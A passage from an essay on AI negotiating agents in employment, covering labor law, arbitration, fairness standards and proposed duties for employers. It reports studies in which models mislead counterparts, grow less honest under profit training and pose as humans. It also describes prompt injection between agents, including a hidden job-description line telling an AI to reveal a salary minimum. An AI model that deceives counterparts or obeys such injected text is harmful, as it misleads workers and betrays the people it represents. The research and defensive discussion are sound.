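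An agent is harder to judge if it is free to change its offer, recalculates after each message and always gets the same result. Justice Frankfurter wrote in a separate opinion in *Truitt* that good faith rules out a "predetermined resolve not to budge" but is compatible with stubbornness. The NLRB would have to look at the talks as a whole. An agent that never increased the total value of its offer would probably be within the law if it supplied data, gave real reasons and accepted swaps that left the employer no worse off. If it rejected such swaps and couldn't explain why, the NLRB might infer that the recalculation was for show.

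Agents could make bad-faith bargaining easier to prove. The NLRB usually has to infer a negotiator's intentions from their behavior, but an agent's instructions are in writing. An instruction to reject all counterproposals would be strong evidence against the employer if the NLRB obtained it. Written instructions could also help an employer by showing that its agent had real authority to compromise.

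The GE ruling also weakens the commitment tactic that Schelling described, which works only if the other side believes the limit is fixed. GE made its firmness believable by announcing it to everyone, and this publicity was a large part of what the court condemned. Judge Waterman, who agreed with the majority, added that a company may advertise its offer and call it fair, but shouldn't advertise that it will never be persuaded to change it. An employer would therefore take a serious legal risk by telling its workforce that its AI had calculated the right wage and would accept no changes. A job applicant who faces the same tactic when negotiating salary has no comparable protection.

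Employers could also be tempted to use software to bypass the union. During the 1960 strike, GE offered some local branches separate deals to return to work, and the court found this unlawful whether or not the terms were better than those offered to the national union. But it allowed a letter from a manager in Louisville that only repeated the company's existing proposal. By the same reasoning, a company chatbot could explain an offer to employees but could not ask them what it would take to end a strike. A chatbot can hold thousands of these conversations at once, so a badly designed one could break the rule on a much larger scale than GE's managers did. Morgan Lewis gives a similar warning about AI-run focus groups.

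### What the law leaves to bargaining strength

The duty to bargain in good faith doesn't guarantee a union any particular term in the final contract. In *H. K. Porter Co. v. NLRB* (1970), a company had refused to deduct union dues from paychecks, although it made similar deductions for insurance and charity. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) found that the company's only reason for refusing was to prevent any contract, and eventually ordered it to accept the clause. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order, holding that the NLRB may make the parties negotiate but can't make either accept a term, and that the results depend on "the bargaining strengths of the parties." Justices Douglas and Stewart dissented because they thought the NLRB should have this power in the rare case where an employer's only aim is to avoid an agreement.

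A more capable agent is a form of bargaining strength, and these cases don't forbid it. An employer's agent could make only honest claims, answer every information request and still get a much better contract for the employer because it noticed trades that the union's negotiators missed. If the talks reached a real impasse, the employer could also impose its last offer.

The penalties for breaking the rules are also mild. The union in *H. K. Porter* won the right to bargain in 1961, and more than eight years later it still had no dues clause. The GE ruling came nine years after the strike. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the NLRB declined to require compensation for workers whose employers unlawfully refuse to bargain in order to challenge a union's election victory. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker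 (2026), the NLRB reasoned that such payments would in effect force the parties into an agreement. That decision covers only one kind of refusal, but an employer whose agent bargained in bad faith could similarly expect an order to resume bargaining, years after the workers had settled for less.

### Bargaining over AI itself

Unions can also use contract talks to limit how an employer uses AI. Kaiser and the Alliance set up a joint group for this in 2025, with 17 representatives from each side. It met for more than 150 hours, and its proposals became part of every local contract in March 2026.

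The agreement created a task force of five labor and five management members to discuss planned AI systems, recommend training and hear concerns, including those about AI in hiring and performance reviews. It also called for Kaiser's 3,500 existing teams of frontline workers and managers to suggest uses for AI. Its preamble promises workers a voice at every stage, from defining the problem to evaluating the result.

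The hardest dispute was over when workers would get involved. The unions wanted a role from the "inception" of any new system. Management said decisions were confidential and spread across the company, and one manager warned that a word as vague as "inception" would lead to many grievances. The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, which management said might not be feasible. According to Kochan and colleagues, the preamble sets out shared values but no clear, enforceable limits. The agreement therefore gives the unions a place to ask questions about AI, but little power to stop a system they object to.

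Members of the joint group used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to sort the two sides' interests and suggest principles for responsible AI, then debated the results. This is a real case of AI in contract talks, but both sides used it together, on a subject where they shared many aims. The researchers didn't observe the pay talks, so their account can't show whether either side used AI there. They also had no access to management's private meetings, and Kochan had advised both sides on worker involvement in AI before the talks began.

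Other unions have won more specific terms. Microsoft agreed with workers at its game company ZeniMax to give notice when AI could affect their jobs, and to bargain over the effects if the union asks. *Union contracts are becoming HR's AI governance playbook* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites an Axios count of roughly 85 to 90 contracts with AI terms at the NewsGuild, a journalists' union. These terms mostly concern AI that changes or replaces members' work. A union worried about an employer's negotiating agent could ask for similar terms, such as notice that the employer is using one.

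A union has to understand the technology to negotiate and enforce such terms. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* describes unions in Ireland, Italy and Pennsylvania whose leaders relied on technical help from other unions, federations or academics. A small local union may not be able to get that help.

Germany's Works Constitution Act requires employers to pay for some outside expertise on AI. German employees can elect a works council, which represents them inside the company and is legally separate from a union. Since 2021, the law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council therefore doesn't have to prove that it needs help, though it and the employer still have to agree on the details. This would help a council examine software that schedules or scores employees.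 It would help less with a gap in pay talks, because unions, not works councils, negotiate most collective pay agreements in Germany.

### Grievances over AI and with AI

A union can enforce a contract's AI terms through grievance arbitration. Politico's contract with the union for its roughly 260 journalists required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing new AI tools, and to have humans oversee the tools' work. In 2024 Politico launched two tools without meeting these conditions, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). One wrote live summaries of political events, and the other produced reports for subscribers. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favor in November 2025. The NewsGuild later announced that both tools are to be shut down under the remedy. The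 union did not need better AI than its employer to win, because the contract set specific conditions that an arbitrator could apply. But the ruling took 15 months, and software can change every few weeks.

In other grievances, AI may help one side more than the other. It can search old cases for similar disputes, summarize testimony and draft arguments, but it may be most useful for deciding which claims to settle. Suppose a union has many claims for $10,000 in back pay. Half have an 80% chance of winning and half a 20% chance, and a hearing costs each side $1,000. A hearing on a strong claim is worth an average of $7,000 to the union, and a hearing on a weak one is worth $1,000. If the union can't tell them apart, it will value every claim at $4,000.

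An employer that can tell strong claims from weak ones will offer $4,000 to settle each strong claim, which would cost it $9,000 on average at a hearing, and let the weak ones go to arbitration. The union then averages $2,500 per claim. If it could judge the odds as well as the employer, it would refuse to settle a strong claim for less than $7,000 and would average at least $4,000 per claim. Experienced union officers would probably notice after a while that the employer only offered to settle claims it expected to lose. The *Acme* ruling also helps them, because they can demand the facts they need to judge a claim before deciding whether to pursue it.

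Drafting tools carry their own risks. In January 2026, the NLRB (2026) observed that a painting company's filing cited cases that, as far as the Board could determine, don't exist. The Board didn't say that AI had produced them, but chatbots often invent citations. A small union that uses a chatbot in place of a lawyer might be less able to catch such errors than an employer with a legal department. The American Arbitration Association's *How Our AI-Powered Labor Arbitration Chatbook Makes Dispute Resolution Accessible* describes a tool, launched by the association in 2025, that may be safer because it answers questions about procedure using a labor arbitration textbook and the association's rules.

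The association also offers an AI Arbitrator. The software organizes the record and summarizes each side's claims, the parties comment on the summaries, and the software then helps draft a ruling. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any changes and signs the final ruling, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator*. The tool was first used in construction disputes decided on documents alone, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* explains. Many grievances are a poor fit for that format because the outcome may depend on which witness the arbitrator believes, for example about whether a supervisor told a worker to skip a safety check.

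Labor arbitrators have been slow to adopt AI. The National Academy of Arbitrators (2025) surveyed 219 of its members in late 2024 and found low use, little familiarity, ethical concerns and some interest in using AI to summarize material. More may use it now, since the survey is two years old and the tools have improved a great deal. The academy has since issued an advisory opinion on arbitrators' use of AI, according to the Miami-Dade Bar's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Labor Arbitration*. Arbitration is confidential, which makes it hard to establish how much arbitrators actually use AI, as Bloomberg Law's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* points out.

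If arbitrators came to rely on AI drafts, a new capability gap could open. An employer could run its arguments through a model similar to the arbitrator's hundreds of times before the hearing and keep the version that won most often. A union with access to the same model could do this too, at little cost, but a union that didn't know which model the arbitrator used could end up testing its arguments on the wrong one.

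## Competing standards of fair bargaining

Suppose the running example ends with a wage of $71,000. The employer's agent could have gone up to $90,000, and the worker, who bargained alone, would have accepted $70,000, so the worker gains $1,000 and the employer gains $19,000. A union could appeal to the duty of good-faith bargaining, but an individual applicant can't, so whether the employer's agent behaved well is mostly an ethical question. The answer depends on whether we judge what the agent said, how the worker came to agree, how the wage compares with the market, or how the two sides divided the gains.

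### Loyalty to the principal, honesty to the counterpart

Under the most permissive standard, an agent owes its principal the best lawful deal and owes the counterpart only honesty. American lawyers work under a rule like this, Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which forbids a lawyer to knowingly make "a false statement of material fact or law" to a third person. It also forbids silence that would assist a client's crime or fraud. Otherwise, a lawyer generally has no duty to tell the other side relevant facts, according to a paper from the University of Texas School of Law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists Rule 4.1 among the rules that govern lawyers in collective bargaining.

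The rule's official commentary allows some bluffing. According to *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, from the legal training publisher PLI, negotiators don't ordinarily treat estimates of value, or statements about what a party would settle for, as statements of material fact. But The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) describes an ethics committee's example of a false statement of material fact, in which a lawyer misstates a cost that is really only $20 per employee. State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* similarly doesn't allow bluffing about specific claims that someone could check.

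A lawyer who negotiated the $71,000 wage could therefore have kept quiet about the $90,000 limit. The lawyer could probably also have said "We won't go above $71,000," because that concerns the employer's intentions. But it would have been wrong to claim falsely that the job's budget was $71,000 or that nobody else in the job earned more. The size of the worker's gain would not change any of these judgments.

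Rule 4.1 doesn't bind software or most recruiters, and its wording would be a poor fit for software because it covers only statements that a lawyer knows to be false. A language model can generate a false budget figure without anyone at the company knowing. A similar rule for agents would protect workers only if employers were held responsible for false statements that nobody intended.

The loyalty standard also relies on the counterpart to look after their own interests. That is reasonable between two law firms, but the worker in the example had nobody to tell them that a "final" offer might not be final. Defenders can reply that divided loyalty would be worse, because workers couldn't rely on an agent that eased off whenever it was winning, and they may need a loyal agent more than employers do. This is a good argument for loyalty, but it doesn't justify bluffing, since an agent can bargain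 hard without making false statements.

### The ethics of bluffing

The law professor James White took up this problem in *Machiavelli and the Bar* (1980), while the Model Rules were still a draft. He argued that successful negotiators differ from others in their "capacity both to mislead and not to be misled," a line quoted in *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*. In *Shrewd Bargaining*, Dees and Cramton cite White's view that misleading an opponent about one's settling point is the essence of negotiation. If White is right, a ban on bluffing would mainly disadvantage the lawyers who obeyed it.

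Others disagree about whether this makes bluffing acceptable. Slaw's *The Myth of the Honest Negotiator* defends a small range of deception by honorable lawyers. Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie*, holds that lying in a business negotiation is as wrong as lying anywhere else, and that negotiators benefit in practice from not doing it. The philosopher Alan Strudler considers deception about a reservation price morally harmless. Dees and Cramton reply in *Deception and Mutual Trust* that such deception is regrettable even when justified, in the sense that the world would be better with less of it.

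The best defense of bluffing is that it deceives nobody who knows the conventions. Two lawyers understand that "our final offer" may not be final, but a job applicant who negotiates once every few years may take the words literally, especially when they come from software that seems to be reporting a fixed setting. The bluff then works because the applicant doesn't know the convention that is supposed to excuse it.

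Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is stricter than Rule 4.1. Under it, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone, including by creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Claude may decline to share information. If it were negotiating for the employer, it could refuse to reveal the $90,000 limit but could not claim that the employer would stop at $71,000.

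The document exempts "performative" assertions, which both sides know are not the speaker's own views. Bluffs between experienced negotiators might fit that description, but a bluff that an applicant believes does not.

It is also unclear which of Claude's duties would apply to an applicant in an employer's chat interview. The applicant could be the other party to a negotiation, whom Anthropic treats as someone Claude doesn't work for. But the applicant could also count as a user, since Anthropic says that people who type messages to a company's Claude-based product usually do, and Claude owes users some protections that the company can't remove.

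An honest agent can still make low offers, but to keep its limit private, it has to decline every question about whether it has reached that limit. If it confirmed the limit when it had reached it and declined to comment at other times, every refusal would reveal that more money was available.

### Informed consent without manipulation

Under a fair-process standard, a bargain's fairness depends on how the worker came to agree, whatever the wage. The worker must understand the deal, and the employer's agent must not manipulate them. Anthropic defines manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency." Such means include exploiting a psychological weakness, but not using evidence, good arguments, or accurate and relevant appeals to emotion.

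The $71,000 wage would pass if the worker knew the duties and the usual pay, realized they could make a counteroffer, and had a week to decide. The same wage would fail if the agent noticed from the worker's messages that they were afraid of rejection and kept mentioning other candidates until the worker gave in, even if everything the agent said about those candidates was true.

It is hard to say how much a worker must know to count as informed. Requiring knowledge of the employer's limit would leave little to negotiate, while requiring only knowledge of the salary would let almost any deal count as fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) argues that unequal information is not always unfair, since gathering it takes time and money and professors may charge for what they know. An employer that had paid for a salary survey could make the same argument. A reasonable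 compromise is that workers should know what they need to judge an offer, such as normal pay for the job, but need not know what the job is worth to the employer.

Persuasion is also hard to distinguish from manipulation. An opening offer of $70,500 may pull the final wage down through anchoring, but if that counts as manipulation, so does almost every low opening offer. One test is whether a tactic would still work if the agent explained it. If the agent kept mentioning rivals because the worker seemed frightened, a worker who learned this would probably resist the pressure. The test is imperfect because anchoring can affect even people who know about it.

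A more serious objection is that a worker whose rent is due may accept $71,000 even when the process is flawless. Defenders can answer that the agent didn't cause the worker's poverty, and that an adult who understands the offer and wants the job is entitled to take it. This is a good reason not to overrule the worker, but it doesn't show that the employer's low offer was fair.

### Exploitation and the competitive price

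Most philosophers define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, both sides can gain from an exploitative deal. Someone who charges a lost hiker $1,000 for a bottle of water may save the hiker's life and still exploit them. Similarly, the worker who accepts $71,000 might be better off than with no deal but worse off than with a fair one.

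The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed that the fair price is what something would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market, without unequal information or undue pressure. At that price, neither side takes special advantage of the other's poor judgment or vulnerability. If competitive pay for a job is $80,000, an employer exploits a worker who accepts $71,000 because their rent is overdue. A salary of $71,000 would not be exploitative if that were the competitive rate, even if the employer would have paid $90,000.

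John Locke drew a similar distinction in the 17th century. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because the price there was high for everyone, but that it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sold for 100. When an employer sets pay with software, lowering everyone's pay because business is slow resembles charging the town more for corn, while offering one worker less because the software has inferred that worker's debts resembles overcharging the captain.

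Wertheimer's benchmark is hard to apply where employers already hold wages down. Suppose strong competition would put pay at $84,000, but the only three local employers all pay about $72,000. A salary survey would show $72,000, and an offer of $71,000 would look nearly normal. The benchmark is the hypothetical $84,000, which nobody can look up. AI could make the benchmark even harder to apply. If most employers' agents hired workers at $71,000, market pay would drift toward that figure, and each deal would look normal.

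Some critics also reject the benchmark itself. Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* cites Ruth Sample's complaint that Wertheimer never explains why the market price should be the fair one. Wertheimer claimed less than this suggests, since he allowed that a competitive price might be unjust for other reasons. An older account by the economists A. C. Pigou and Joan Robinson sets a higher standard, under which employers exploit workers if they pay them less than the value their work adds. If that value is $90,000, even a wage of $80,000 would be exploitative. But each additional worker usually adds less than the one before, so this account can require unequal pay for identical work.

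The employer might also object that it had no duty to hire this worker, and that hiring them at $71,000 can't be worse than not hiring them, because it left both sides better off. Philosophers call the second point the nonworseness claim, and most who study exploitation doubt it. One reason to limit low offers despite this objection is that the employer may then make a better one. An employer that values the job at $90,000 would still hire at $80,000 if it couldn't pay less. But if it valued the job at only $75,000, the same limit would leave the worker without the job.

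Bargaining through software makes it harder to say who is to blame for exploitation. Benjamin Ferguson argues that a person exploits someone only if they gain unfairly and believe, or have good reason to believe, that their gain wrongs the other person. A manager who never read the software's messages could plead ignorance, but one who had told it to find the lowest wage each applicant would accept ought to have known what would happen.

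### Three ways to divide the surplus

Under a fair-division standard, fairness depends on how much each side gains. The simplest version is an equal split, which gives a wage of $80,000, or $9,000 more than the worker got. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could possibly have gained. If both sides value every dollar equally, these two solutions also give a wage of $80,000.

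The table adds two cases in which the rules disagree. In the first, the worker's satisfaction rises with the square root of their gain, so the first few thousand dollars matter most. In the second, both sides value every dollar equally, but the employer cannot pay more than $84,000.

| Rule | Information needed | Basic case | First dollars matter most | $84,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Both sides' limits | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
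| Nash | Limits, possible deals, and how each side values its gains | $80,000 | $76,667 | $80,000 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The same, including each side's best possible result | $80,000 | $77,639 | $78,235 |

The cap reduces the most the worker could gain from $20,000 to $14,000, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them less, even though a wage of $80,000 is still possible. An employer could therefore lower the supposedly fair wage by adopting a cap it never expected to reach. Nash's solution is unaffected by the cap, but it can leave one side worse off when new terms would let both do better. Suppose the best available deal gives each side 75 points out of 100, and then such terms become possible. Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of the two scores, might now give the employer 100 points and the worker 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would instead give each side about 77.

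Both formulas give less to a worker who badly needs the first few thousand dollars. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) gets a similar result from a model in which tougher bargaining makes talks more likely to fail: the more risk-averse side ends up with less. This may be a good prediction without being a good moral rule. As Kibris explains, researchers sometimes treat the conditions behind a bargaining solution as descriptions of how real negotiations work.

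All three rules also take the worker's $70,000 minimum as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveler who has lost everything but a phone in a burglary and needs money at once. With more time, the traveler might sell the phone for $1,000, but would now take $100 from the only buyer available. A formula that starts from $100 produces a lower "fair" price because of the traveler's bad luck. The same applies to a worker who would accept $70,000 only because they have no savings.

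The encyclopedia's main objection to the equal split is that it can imply that the hiker is exploiting the seller. If staying alive is worth $1 million to the hiker, paying $1,000 for water leaves the hiker with 99.9% of the surplus. A defender could reply that such extreme cases are rare in hiring, because little depends on one salary for most applicants. This reply is less convincing for someone who would lose their home without the job.

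An agent would also struggle to apply these rules during a negotiation, because each side would have a reason to misreport its limit. If the employer claimed a limit of $80,000 instead of its real limit of $90,000, the equal split would fall to $75,000. An auditor with both sides' records could apply the rules more reliably afterwards.

Current agents rarely reach deals that are both efficient and fairly even. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested agents on 160 negotiation tasks. Claude's deals came close to the largest possible total gain 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4's 14.5%, but only about 8% of each model's deals did so and were also reasonably balanced. A deal that achieves the largest possible gain counts as balanced if neither side takes more than 72% of it. In the running example, any wage between about $75,500 and $84,500 would qualify.

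Agents can also mistake an even split of items for an even split of gains. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. In nearly half of those rounds, the pair could have done better, because the agents had different projects and needed different things. An agent that settled at the midpoint on both salary and remote work could similarly miss a trade that would help both sides.

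### The parity test

Unlike these standards, a parity test would directly measure how much the worker lost because of the capability gap. It would check whether the worker would have accepted the same terms with an equally capable agent. The test builds on Nash's assumption that the two bargainers are equally skilled.

The test has to cover the whole negotiation, not just the final offer. If the employer's last offer is $71,000 and the worker's best alternative pays $70,000, even a highly capable agent would advise accepting. It is better to compare the offer with the wage the talks would have produced if the worker had had that agent from the start.

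An employer could estimate what the worker would have gotten with an equally capable agent by rerunning the talks many times with a copy of its own agent representing the worker. With human negotiators, this estimate would be guesswork. If the reruns averaged $78,000 and the actual settlement was about $71,000, the capability gap cost the worker about $7,000. The copy would need the worker's real preferences and the same data as the employer's agent, or the two sides would still have unequal information.

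Giving both sides equally capable agents wouldn't remove the worker's other disadvantages. In Rubinstein's model, a worker five times as impatient as the employer gets only $73,333, even if both sides bargain perfectly. If that describes this worker, equal agents would add only $2,333 to the $71,000 wage. The remaining $6,667 shortfall from an even split would come from the worker's need for money, and savings or a rival job offer would do more to reduce it than a better agent would.

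The wage reached by equally matched agents would also depend on the model used. Liang and Xu found that bargaining between two equally matched OpenAI agents favored the seller, while bargaining between two Alibaba agents favored the buyer.

The test's biggest weakness is that people normally accept unequal skill. A company may hire a better lawyer than its rival, and an athlete may hire the best sports agent. Few people think this alone makes their contracts unfair. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* asks whether inequality between AI agents would be any worse than existing inequality.

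A defender of the test could reply that it could serve as a warning that an employer should examine its agent's conduct more closely, without making every advantage illegitimate. A failed test would also matter more if the employer had forced applicants to use its software and barred them from bringing their own agent than in the case of an athlete, whose team can hire a negotiator too.

### How an AI advantage differs from a good lawyer's

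One AI hiring agent can bargain with every applicant, while a talented lawyer can handle only a limited number of negotiations. If 1,000 workers accept $71,000 instead of $80,000, the employer saves $9 million a year. Scale alone can't make this unfair, because the employer could save the same amount per hire by posting a fixed wage of $71,000. But workers can see a posted wage, compare it with others and complain about it together. If the agent instead offers each person slightly more than the least they would accept, the 1,000 workers may all have different wages and no single figure to dispute.

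Anthropic also argues that because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* raises a similar concern, that repeated dealings with agents that take as much as they can might wear down people's habit of fairness. The people in its experiment consistently proposed fair trades, although nothing rewarded them for doing so.

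Speed is a weaker reason to treat AI differently. An agent that replies within seconds can make a person feel rushed, and they may agree before asking a friend for advice. But the harm comes more from the deadline than from the technology, since a human recruiter can also demand an answer on the phone, and an employer can easily give applicants a week to respond to its agent.

Losses that people don't notice are a better reason to intervene. In Project Deal, participants gave nearly identical fairness ratings to deals made by the stronger and weaker agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that intervening in a deal that benefits both sides may be easier to justify if the exploited person doesn't know that better terms are available. The worker who accepts $71,000 is in this position if they would have held out for more had they known they could get it.

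Workers who bargain with human recruiters rarely learn the employer's limit either, so not knowing that a better deal was available is not unique to bargaining with AI. But a worker who sees a lawyer across the table knows to be careful and may hire one too, while a worker chatting with a friendly interview program may not realize that a negotiation has begun. The loyalty standard is hardest to defend there, because it depends on workers to protect their own interests.

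## Duties that would put fair conduct into practice

A job applicant can't invoke the duty of good-faith bargaining, so protection against an employer's AI agent would have to come mostly from new laws, AI companies' own rules or the employer's restraint. The proposed duties differ a good deal in how easily an outsider could check them and in whether they would raise pay.

### Disclosing the agent and what it can do

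A worker in an AI-run interview may not notice that pay talks have begun. A rule could require the employer to state, before anyone names a figure, that software is about to negotiate, whom it represents and whether it can change the offer. A regulator could check compliance by sending in test applicants, and the disclosure would cost the employer almost nothing.

Agents may not disclose on their own that they are AI. The blogger dgallitelli writes that the agents in Project Deal never identified themselves as AI and spoke as if they were the people they represented. One made up a story about moving into a new home. This probably did little harm because all the participants knew that agents were doing the trading, but a job applicant who got such messages from a named recruiter could easily think a person had written them.

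An agent's capability is harder to disclose. The name of the model would mean little to most applicants, and a higher-ranked model isn't always the tougher bargainer. Past results would be more useful. Suppose an employer had to publish that applicants who countered its agent's first offer ended up with $3,000 more, on average, than those who accepted it. The next applicant would know to make a counteroffer, and an auditor could check the figure against hiring records. Employers would resist this much more than a simple label, because it would cost them money whenever it led an applicant to negotiate a higher offer.

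The same duty could hurt workers who use their own agents. In the group bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, players labeled AI earned about 18% less. The duty would also be hard to enforce. Loosemore (2026) notes in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for organizations that will have to deal with their customers' agents, that some agents sign their traffic digitally, while others work inside the person's own browser and may look exactly like that person.

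### False and misleading statements

A duty not to make false statements of fact would cover claims about the job's budget, the employer's rules, rival candidates and what colleagues earn. The employer could give its agent a list of approved facts and use separate software to block any message containing a figure that isn't on the list. An auditor could later compare the messages with the budget at the time they were sent. The employer would no longer be able to bluff about these subjects.

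Current models mislead when they bargain for profit. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models each bargain against a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap, 320 times per model. In some trials, one agent knew both sides' limits and the other knew only the range that its counterpart's limit fell in. GPT-5.2 then rated the informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 2 meant the agent kept its limit private without misleading anyone, and a score of 1 meant its claims were misleading but technically true. The averages ranged from 1.01 to 1.26.

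Outright lies were rare, so a ban on false statements alone would still allow most of this behavior. A broader ban on misleading people would cover it but would be harder to enforce. An auditor can check whether the budget was $71,000, but may not be able to tell whether "that would be a stretch for us" was misleading.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest overall honesty score of the five models, although under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not create false impressions. The score is weak evidence that it is less honest than the others, because the judge was an OpenAI model and may have favored its own company's style. But all five models scored well below 2, so a developer's written principles don't guarantee honest bargaining.

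The agents gained nothing from the deception. The informed agent averaged only 28% to 42% of the surplus because it tended to concede toward the less informed agent's ambitious opening figure. An employer using one of these models might therefore lose little by forbidding it to mislead.

Training for profit makes the problem worse. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its own share of the surplus. Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, which would be $9,000 in the running example, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. Training the seller lowered honesty by up to 0.72, and in one version the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. The model became less honest without being rewarded for deceiving, so a company that tunes a hiring agent to save money on each offer should test its honesty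 before and after tuning.

The researchers didn't test agents that had been told to be honest, so their results can't show whether such an instruction would work. Agents do follow some instructions that leave their principals worse off. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's work, some of the more cooperative agents in Project Swap accepted books that ranked lower on their principals' lists so that everyone could take one home. But agents in the product simulations often revealed budgets they had been told to protect, so an employer shouldn't rely on an instruction alone.

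Someone also has to be responsible when an agent makes a false statement that nobody intended. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* lists three candidates: the organization that deployed the agent, the AI provider and the person who wrote the instructions. In hiring, the employer is the most sensible choice, because it keeps the money a false claim saves and can test the agent before using it.

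### Data about a worker's need for money

Another duty would forbid an employer from lowering an offer because it has learned that the applicant is in debt, out of work or behind on the rent. Colorado's HB26-1210, which was vetoed, would have imposed a similar limit. This duty addresses the clearest wrong under Wertheimer's standard, which is offering someone less because they are desperate.

Banning the purchase of credit data wouldn't be enough, because applicants also reveal financial need in conversation. One who writes that she needs to start by Monday because her savings have run out has shown the agent that she is in a weak position to bargain. The employer could have a separate program, with no access to the chat, set the offer based on the job, the budget and the applicant's experience. The language model would only explain the offer and pass on relevant evidence, such as a qualification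 or a rival offer.

A regulator could test for violations without seeing any code. It could send in 200 pairs of equally qualified applicants, have one in each pair mention money trouble, and compare the final offers. If the applicants who mentioned it averaged $1,500 less, the employer would have to explain the gap. Varying the home address in the same way would show whether the software was using a poor neighborhood as a substitute for debt records.

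A ban on personalized offers could cost employers a lot. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra on personalized consumer prices. They estimated that personalization raised profit by 19% over the best single price and cut consumers' total gains by 23%, though more than 60% of consumers paid less. If pay followed the same pattern, a ban would benefit workers as a group but lower the offers most of them received.

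Employers would also avoid some resentment. In another experiment that Xie cites, by Anderson and Simester, customers who saw a deep discount on an item they had recently bought for more ordered 14.8% less over the next 28 months. The effect was largest among the firm's best customers. Workers who learn that a colleague got $6,000 more for the same job may react at least as strongly, and they may be among the people the employer most wants to keep.

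### Tampering with the other side's agent

If both sides have agents, one agent could attack the other instead of bargaining with it. In prompt injection, an agent puts instructions in its message to try to make the other side's model follow them. Colliander reports that one agent in Vaccaro's competition tried this. An employer's agent could hide a line in a job description that tells any AI reading it to state the applicant's minimum salary.

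A ban on hidden text and commands in messages would not burden an honest employer, and an auditor could check compliance by searching stored messages. The difficult cases involve visible text. A person could easily ignore the argument that "a cooperative agent would share its minimum," but a model might treat it as an instruction. A reasonable rule would forbid messages that work only because the reader is a machine.

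Workers' agents also need protection that doesn't depend on the employer's good behavior. The safest design keeps the reservation wage out of the language model. A separate program stores the $70,000 figure and returns only whether the model may accept a given offer, so the model has no figure to reveal. An attacker could still try to find the figure by getting the model to test one offer after another, so the program should limit the number of tries.

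An agent can be too suspicious as well. If it dismisses a true statement that the budget closes on Friday, the worker may lose the job. The agents in the rice and soap experiment were instead too trusting. When their counterpart knew both limits and they didn't, they scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them.

### Time, appeals and records

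A minimum period for considering an offer, such as a week, would let an applicant ask friends, check what the job usually pays or get a rival offer. Timestamps would show whether the employer complied. The employer would have to keep the job open during that time, and its second-choice candidate might go elsewhere. A week would be unworkable for a seasonal job that starts the next day, so the period would have to depend on the job.

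Applicants could also have the right to take an offer to a person who can change it. If an employer hires 1,000 people a year, one in ten appeals, and each appeal takes half an hour, a manager would spend 50 hours a year on appeals. The employer's larger loss would be that it could no longer gain by claiming that its software won't go higher, since applicants would know that someone can overrule it. If 100 appeals in a row changed nothing, an auditor would have good reason to suspect that the manager had no real authority.

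These duties would be hard to enforce without records. An employer would have to keep the agent's instructions, the data it used, and every message and offer, and let a regulator or an independent auditor see a sample. Workers often can't tell that an agent has cost them money, but an auditor who saw 1,000 settlements might notice that one group regularly got less. Storage is cheap, so employers would worry more about exposing their pay limits and creating evidence for lawsuits. Applicants might not want strangers reading about their finances.

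Auditors should check an agent's offers as well as the wording of its messages. After the profit training, Qwen3-8B's messages stayed bland and polite while its offers moved past the point where the other side should have walked away. An auditor who searched only for threats and lies would have missed the change in its offers.

An audit also has to cover whatever the two sides disagree about. Xie distinguishes proof of what an agent believed from proof of what rule it followed. Proof that an employer's agent ignored debt records wouldn't show that the job was worth only $75,000 to the employer. In Xie's model, sellers tend to supply too little proof when they get no benefit from sparing buyers the work of checking, which suggests that voluntary audits wouldn't be enough. But sellers can also supply too much proof. If an employer had an auditor certify its $72,000 salary cap, the cap would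 be more believable, and the employer could use it to hold down pay.

### What an agent owes its own principal

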